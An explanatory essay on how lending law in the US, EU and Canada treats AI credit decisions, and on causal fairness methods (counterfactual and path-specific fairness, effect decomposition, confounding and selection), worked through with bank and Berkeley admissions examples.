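In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the specific main reasons for the decision. JD Supra's *AI Trends For 2026* notes that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has previously said that lenders' notices must meaningfully explain decisions made with AI, even if the lender bought the model from another company. But under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, lenders needn't explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. The lender in the earlier example could comply by naming card debt as a reason,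 even though paying it off from savings would lower the woman's score.

On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a rule removing the disparate-impact doctrine from Regulation B, with effect from 21 July. Under the doctrine, a lender can be liable for a neutral policy that disadvantages a protected group unless the policy serves a legitimate need. This requires asking whether the policy caused the disparity, but the lender doesn't have to explain what causes default. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* says the agency had never before taken the position that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't authorise such liability. The rule's other main changes concern discouraging applicants and special credit programmes, so the duty to give reasons remains.

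The courts may disagree with the agency. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes the second suit against the rule, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed on 29 October. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Some states are moving the other way. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the industry's objection that New Jersey's rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices. Coots and colleagues found a case of this conflict, in which the simplest way to correct unequal prices was to use race and gender.

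In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on automated credit checks in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a customer who had been refused a mobile phone contract. The court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. It suggested that a company might meet this requirement by telling them how far different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation can describe the model accurately and still be bad advice. For example, it may be true that an applicant would have got a loan with no card debt and everything else unchanged, but that doesn't mean paying off the debt would get her the loan.

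The EU's AI Act classifies the use of AI to assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for such uses to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The Act also provides a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, but this doesn't require a causal model of the applicant's finances. ACPR notes that European financial rules often protect customers by having firms refuse unsuitable loans or sales, whereas the AI Act focuses more on people whom lenders exclude.

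Canada's model-risk guideline, E-23, takes effect on 1 May 2027. *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026) reported in July that banks and insurers had less than a year to prepare to show regulators how their AI makes decisions. This also requires a faithful account of the model, but for the supervisor rather than the rejected applicant. The imaginary bank could explain exactly how its model arrives at 5% for low-income applicants, but a supervisor would have to ask how the bank had tested the model on people it used to reject to discover that the true figure is 15%.

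## Why fairness verdicts depend on the causal diagram

Alcarva's approval ratios showed that a marginalised group got fewer loans, but not why. Many researchers therefore judge fairness by how group membership affects a decision. This requires a causal diagram, and people who draw it differently can reach opposite verdicts from the same records.

*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) uses admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s to explain why equal rates aren't enough. Men were 14 percentage points more likely than women to get in. In one of the paper's two models, the university ignores gender, but more women apply to departments with low admission rates. In the other, the university ignores departments and favours men by 14 percentage points. Both models produce the same gap, but the university discriminates directly only in the second. Other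 cases are harder, but data on departments would settle this one, because in the first model men and women who apply to the same department have the same chance of admission.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Write A for the group, X for the other recorded details and Ŷ(a) for the prediction that a person would get as a member of group a. The requirement is

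P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other group a′. The definition concerns individuals because averages can hide discrimination. If a lender favoured half of a group and penalised the other half equally, the average effect of membership would be zero.

A model meets the requirement if it uses only variables that group membership doesn't affect, directly or indirectly. Leaving out only group membership can make a model less fair. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone will overcharge members of that group. If the insurer also uses race, a linear model can subtract the part of the colour preference that reflects race and keep the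 part that reflects aggression.

Making a model counterfactually fair usually makes it somewhat less accurate. Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year grades from a survey of 21,790 US law students. The typical error was 0.873 with all variables, 0.894 without race and sex, and 0.918 and 0.929 for two counterfactually fair models. To test whether the other two models were fair, they assumed that one of their own causal models was true.

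Berkeley's admissions would also fail counterfactual fairness if the university ignored gender, because a woman might have chosen another department had she been a man. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, if nothing confounds gender in this example, counterfactual fairness requires equal admission rates for men and women, even when a gap in those rates comes entirely from their choice of department.

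**Path-specific fairness** labels each causal path as fair or unfair and forbids only effects along the unfair ones. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, describe the usual treatment of the Berkeley admissions case, which labels the direct path from gender to admission unfair and the path through department fair. Someone could reasonably object to the second label, because in Plečko and Bareinboim's example, social pressure is one reason fewer women apply to science departments.

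### Splitting a gap into parts

Plečko and Bareinboim divide a gap in decisions between groups into three parts. The direct effect runs straight from group to decision, and the indirect effect runs through mediators. The spurious effect comes from causes that group and decision share. They link the direct effect to the legal idea of disparate treatment and the other two to disparate impact.

*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) writes the calculation as

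gap = total effect + spurious effect  
total effect = direct effect − reversed indirect effect

The reversed indirect effect is the change in group 1's outcomes if its members stayed in group 1 but had the mediators they would have had in group 2.

Suppose a bank's model approves 70% of applicants from neighbourhood H and 30% from neighbourhood L, whatever their group. In group 1, 75% of applicants live in H, compared with 37.5% in group 2:

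Group 1: 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60% approved  
Group 2: 0.375 × 70% + 0.625 × 30% = 45% approved

The direct effect is zero because the model does not use group. To explain the 15-point gap, an auditor has to decide how group and neighbourhood are related.

Perhaps landlords turn group 2 away from H. The diagram is then group → neighbourhood → approval, so group has no direct effect on approval. If group 1 lived in the same mix of neighbourhoods as group 2, its approval rate would fall from 60% to 45%, a reversed indirect effect of −15 points. The total effect is the direct effect minus the reversed indirect effect, or 0 − (−15) = 15 points.

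Or perhaps landlords treat everyone alike, and both group and neighbourhood depend on where an applicant's grandparents settled. The diagram is then group ← family history → neighbourhood → approval. Changing only a person's group would not change where they live, so the whole gap in approval rates is spurious.

| How the auditor treats neighbourhood | Source of the 15 points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
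| Group affects it, and using it is unfair | Indirect effect | Discrimination |
| Group affects it, but the bank needs it to predict repayment | Indirect effect | Acceptable by path-specific fairness, but not counterfactually fair |
| It shares a cause with group | Spurious effect | Counterfactually fair |

Even the last verdict is open to challenge, since Plečko and Bareinboim also count spurious effects as a possible source of disparate impact.

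Published diagrams differ on whether group membership affects where people live. In an example about policing, Kusner and colleagues make neighbourhood depend on race because of historically segregated housing. Plečko and Bareinboim's general template gives zip code as an example of a variable that group membership doesn't affect. Binkyte and colleagues (2025) describe heavy policing of Black neighbourhoods as a confounder in predictions of reoffending. An auditor would find the bank's model counterfactually unfair using Kusner and colleagues' diagram, but fair using Plečko and Bareinboim's template.

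### Why more applications don't help

Both diagrams imply that approval rates do not differ by group among applicants from the same neighbourhood. Both can also produce any distribution of the groups across neighbourhoods, so collecting more applications would not distinguish between them.

The gap may also be partly indirect and partly spurious. The indirect effect is 40 points multiplied by the net share of group 2 that group membership keeps out of H. If that share is 37.5%, the indirect effect accounts for all 15 points of the gap, but if it is 12.5%, the indirect effect is 5 points and the other 10 are spurious.

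Evidence from outside the bank could help narrow down which causal diagram is correct. Researchers could send landlords identical enquiries under names typical of each group and compare the replies. This would show whether landlords discriminate now, but not how discrimination affected the applicants' grandparents.

Judging whether the model is fair to one person requires more assumptions, even if everyone accepts the first diagram. Suppose a group 2 applicant lives in L and has a 30% chance of approval. If belonging to group 1 would never have moved anyone from H to L, then 60% of group 2's L residents would have lived in H had they belonged to group 1, and the applicant's chance would have been 54%. If instead all of them would have lived in H, while some of group 2's H residents would have lived in L, the applicant's chance would have been 70%. Both assumptions are consistent with 75%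 of group 1 and 37.5% of group 2 living in H.

Kusner and colleagues concede that such assumptions are generally impossible to refute, even with experimental data on every variable. Relatedly, *Fair Enough?* (2023) notes that the more finely a fairness measure distinguishes between people, the less likely it is that observational data alone can determine it. If the auditor chose wrongly in this example, the error would be in a causal model built on given variables.

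### Missing arrows and hidden confounders

The auditor can be sure that group has no direct effect only because they can see that the model doesn't use it. If loan officers made the decisions, the auditor would have to infer the direct effect from the records, and an unrecorded variable could hide discrimination.

Suppose landlords in H demand higher incomes from group 2, so that 75% of group 2 applicants from H have high incomes, compared with 50% of group 1. If a high income adds 40 points to the chance of approval, fair loan officers would approve group 2 applicants from H at a rate 10 points higher than group 1. Officers who approve 70% of both groups are therefore penalising group 2 by 10 points. An auditor without income data would see no difference within the neighbourhood and report no direct effect. Neighbourhood is a collider because both group and income affect it.

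Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, built predictors that would be counterfactually fair if there were no hidden confounding. They then assumed different amounts of confounding and measured how much a person's prediction would change with their race. On law-school data, unfairness rose quickly at first, then slowly as the assumed confounding correlation went from about 0.1 to 0.9, and then quickly again. They suspect that a slightly wrong model caused the first rise and that numerical problems caused the final one.

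The supposedly fair model's unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary predictors, both on these data and on a survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service. This comparison offers limited reassurance, because the ordinary predictors' unfairness was measured differently, by how far their predictions were from the supposedly fair model's. An ordinary predictor could seem more unfair just by being more accurate.

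Some fairness verdicts hold up when researchers vary the assumed strength of confounding. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) used sex as the protected attribute and estimated the harm along a forbidden direct path at 0.204. The lower bound never fell below 0.172 at any strength of confounding tested. But the forbidden path was known to exist in that test, and varying the strength of confounding doesn't show whether an auditor has drawn the other arrows in the diagram correctly.

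Selection into the data causes a different problem. The usual models treat group membership much like treatment in a randomized trial. This requires that the men in a data set would, on average, resemble the women in it if they had been born female. Fawkes and colleagues doubt that this holds for law-school applicants, since some of the men might never have applied if they had been women.

The assumption provably fails for the Adult data set, a collection of US census records that fairness researchers often use. The data set includes only people who had worked and had earned more than $100 in a year. Women were only 0.475 times as likely as men to be included, but any woman in the census who met these conditions was certain to be. For the usual models to be right, such a woman would have needed a 211% chance (1/0.475) of being included had she been a man, which is impossible.

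The result undermines two earlier path-specific analyses of the Adult data. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* used the same data and attributed about 16 points of a 19-point gender gap in low income to a direct effect. If its diagram makes the same assumption, that figure is doubtful too. "Direct" means only that the effect doesn't pass through a mediator in the diagram, so if the diagram omitted career breaks, for example, their effect on women's income would count as direct.

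Fairness measures that compare rates across groups can also be unreliable. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) examined 14 standard data sets and found at least one of three problems in each: inaccurate outcome labels, people missing from the data, or company policies that affect the outcome. They also tested a model trained on the Adult data to have equal error rates across groups. If up to 5% of the labels were wrong and up to 5% of people were missing, the true difference in error rates could, in an unlikely worst case, be as large as mathematically possible. Comparing approval rates was more robust because it doesn't require knowing who would have repaid.

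### Learned variables with misleading names

A lender might hope to avoid arguments about neighbourhoods by having a network learn latent variables from applicants' records. Suppose one variable is labelled "financial stability" but is half a point lower for group 2 applicants than for equally stable group 1 applicants. If the auditor's diagram has no arrow from group to stability, any decision based on this variable will count as counterfactually fair. The fault would lie in the learned causal representation, which encodes group membership under the label "financial stability". Removing group from the inputs might not help, because the network could infer it from other data, just as networks can recognise race from medical images without being told it.

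An auditor can't tell whether the number measures stability accurately or leaks group membership just by checking whether it is related to group. Group 2 may really be less stable because employers discriminate against it, and an accurate measure would then differ between the groups. The auditor needs a separate measure of stability.

Some methods force the learned variables to have nearly the same distribution in every group. Kusner and colleagues say that this is neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness, and that a causal account of the data has to come first. Such an account can involve strong assumptions. Their own law-school model defines a latent variable called "knowledge" as independent of race and sex. If unequal schools had left the groups with different average knowledge, the variable would be misnamed, because it would measure something closer to a student's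 knowledge relative to their own group, though that might still be a fair basis for admission.

Hidden confounding makes latent variables harder to trust. Kilbertus and colleagues point out that if a model ignores the confounding, the latent variables calculated from that model may still depend on the protected attribute.

### Is race a single trait?

A more basic objection is that a causal diagram can't represent race as one variable with arrows coming out of it. Fawkes and colleagues cite the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu as critics of this approach, and relate the criticism to the common social-science view that race is a social category inseparable from historical differences in resources and opportunity. On this view, growing up in L may be part of what it means to belong to group 2. If so, it makes little sense to ask what would happen if only someone's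 group changed, or to treat neighbourhood as a separate effect of group.

Kusner and colleagues reply that "race" in a diagram is shorthand for many specific things, and that someone might be able to change each of them even if nobody could change them all together. One example is how employers react to names, which researchers have tested by randomizing the names on job applications. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024) also rejects the inference that because race has many components, it can't be a cause.

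The reply is convincing for direct discrimination. If changing the name on an application changes a loan officer's decision, the officer is responding to perceived race, whatever race ultimately is. The reply is weaker for the neighbourhood example. Changing the name doesn't change the applicant's address, so the experiment can't show whether to count neighbourhood as part of race, an effect of it or neither.

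### Which counterfactual?

Even people who accept race and sex as causes may disagree about what it means to change them in a counterfactual. Fawkes and colleagues cite Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) among those who question whether counterfactuals about social categories have a clear meaning. Fawkes and colleagues show one source of the difficulty with a law-school example. If a male applicant had been born female, his schooling and grades might have been different, and in the 1950s he might never have gone to college. If only his sex at the moment of application changed, his grades would stay the same.

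In the bank example, changing an applicant's group when they apply has no effect on approval, but changing it at birth could raise a group 2 applicant's chance of approval.

Defenders can answer that modellers should say which change they mean and when it happens. That removes the ambiguity, but choosing between birth and application is partly a moral decision about how much past disadvantage the bank should correct. Where several causal models remain plausible, Kusner and colleagues suggest requiring approximate fairness under all of them. Silva recommends reporting a range of counterfactual answers instead of a single one. For the group 2 applicant in L, the range would be 54% to 70%.

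Fawkes and colleagues also worry that a counterfactually fair model could be unfair to an applicant who did well despite a severe disability, by treating them as an average applicant without one. Silva replies that a model can combine the scores a person would have had with and without the disability. Suppose the disability lowers entrance test scores by 10 points, and two applicants, one of them disabled, both score 160. The disabled applicant would have scored 170 without the disability, and the other would have scored 150 with it. Averaging each applicant's two scores gives 165 for the disabled applicant and 155 for the other.

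This works if the model correctly estimates how much the disability lowers scores. But if only exceptional disabled students apply, their average score may equal everyone else's, and a model trained on applicants could estimate that the disability has no effect. The reply therefore doesn't resolve Fawkes and colleagues' concern about selection.

### Equal rates under another name

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the causal analysis behind counterfactual fairness achieves little more than demographic parity, meaning equal approval rates across groups. They offer proofs that a counterfactually fair algorithm has equal rates, and that any algorithm with equal rates needs only a trivial change to become counterfactually fair. In their tests, two simple methods were fairer, more accurate and faster than three existing algorithms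 for counterfactual fairness.

Silva shows that neither claim holds in general. The bank's model is a counterexample to the first if neighbourhood and group share a cause but neither affects the other. In that case the model is counterfactually fair, yet it approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other.

Suppose a lender's scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, so any cut-off gives equal approval rates. Let ρ be the correlation between a person's score and the score they would have had in the other group. If ρ is 1, nobody's score depends on their group. If ρ is 0.5, people who scored 2 would have scored 1 on average in the other group. Nobody can observe both scores for the same person, so the data fit either value.

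Silva traces the error in the proof to treating a number calculated from the data as if it were a real background cause. An auditor who trusted the "financial stability" label because the number passed a statistical test would make a similar mistake.

Rosenblatt and Witter describe common practice more accurately. Fawkes and colleagues prove that any predictor that is counterfactually fair under the usual models has equal rates across groups in the data. If selection has made those models wrong, the predictor may achieve only equal rates. A lender could then get the same result more simply by equalising rates directly.

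### Fair predictions and real risks

Silva sees more merit in the criticism that a counterfactually fair prediction may ignore a real danger. Suppose a group 2 business owner has a 30% chance of defaulting on a loan because customers are prejudiced, but would have a 20% chance in group 1. A model that averages the two predicts 25%. If the bank lends to 100 such owners, it will expect 25 to default, but 30 will.

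Silva argues that lenders can still use an ordinary forecast to screen out extreme risks, and that society should share the cost of the remaining failures, for instance through public funds or tax incentives for banks. Without such support, a bank has a financial reason to choose whichever diagram makes the gap look acceptable, so someone other than the bank should check how the diagram was drawn.
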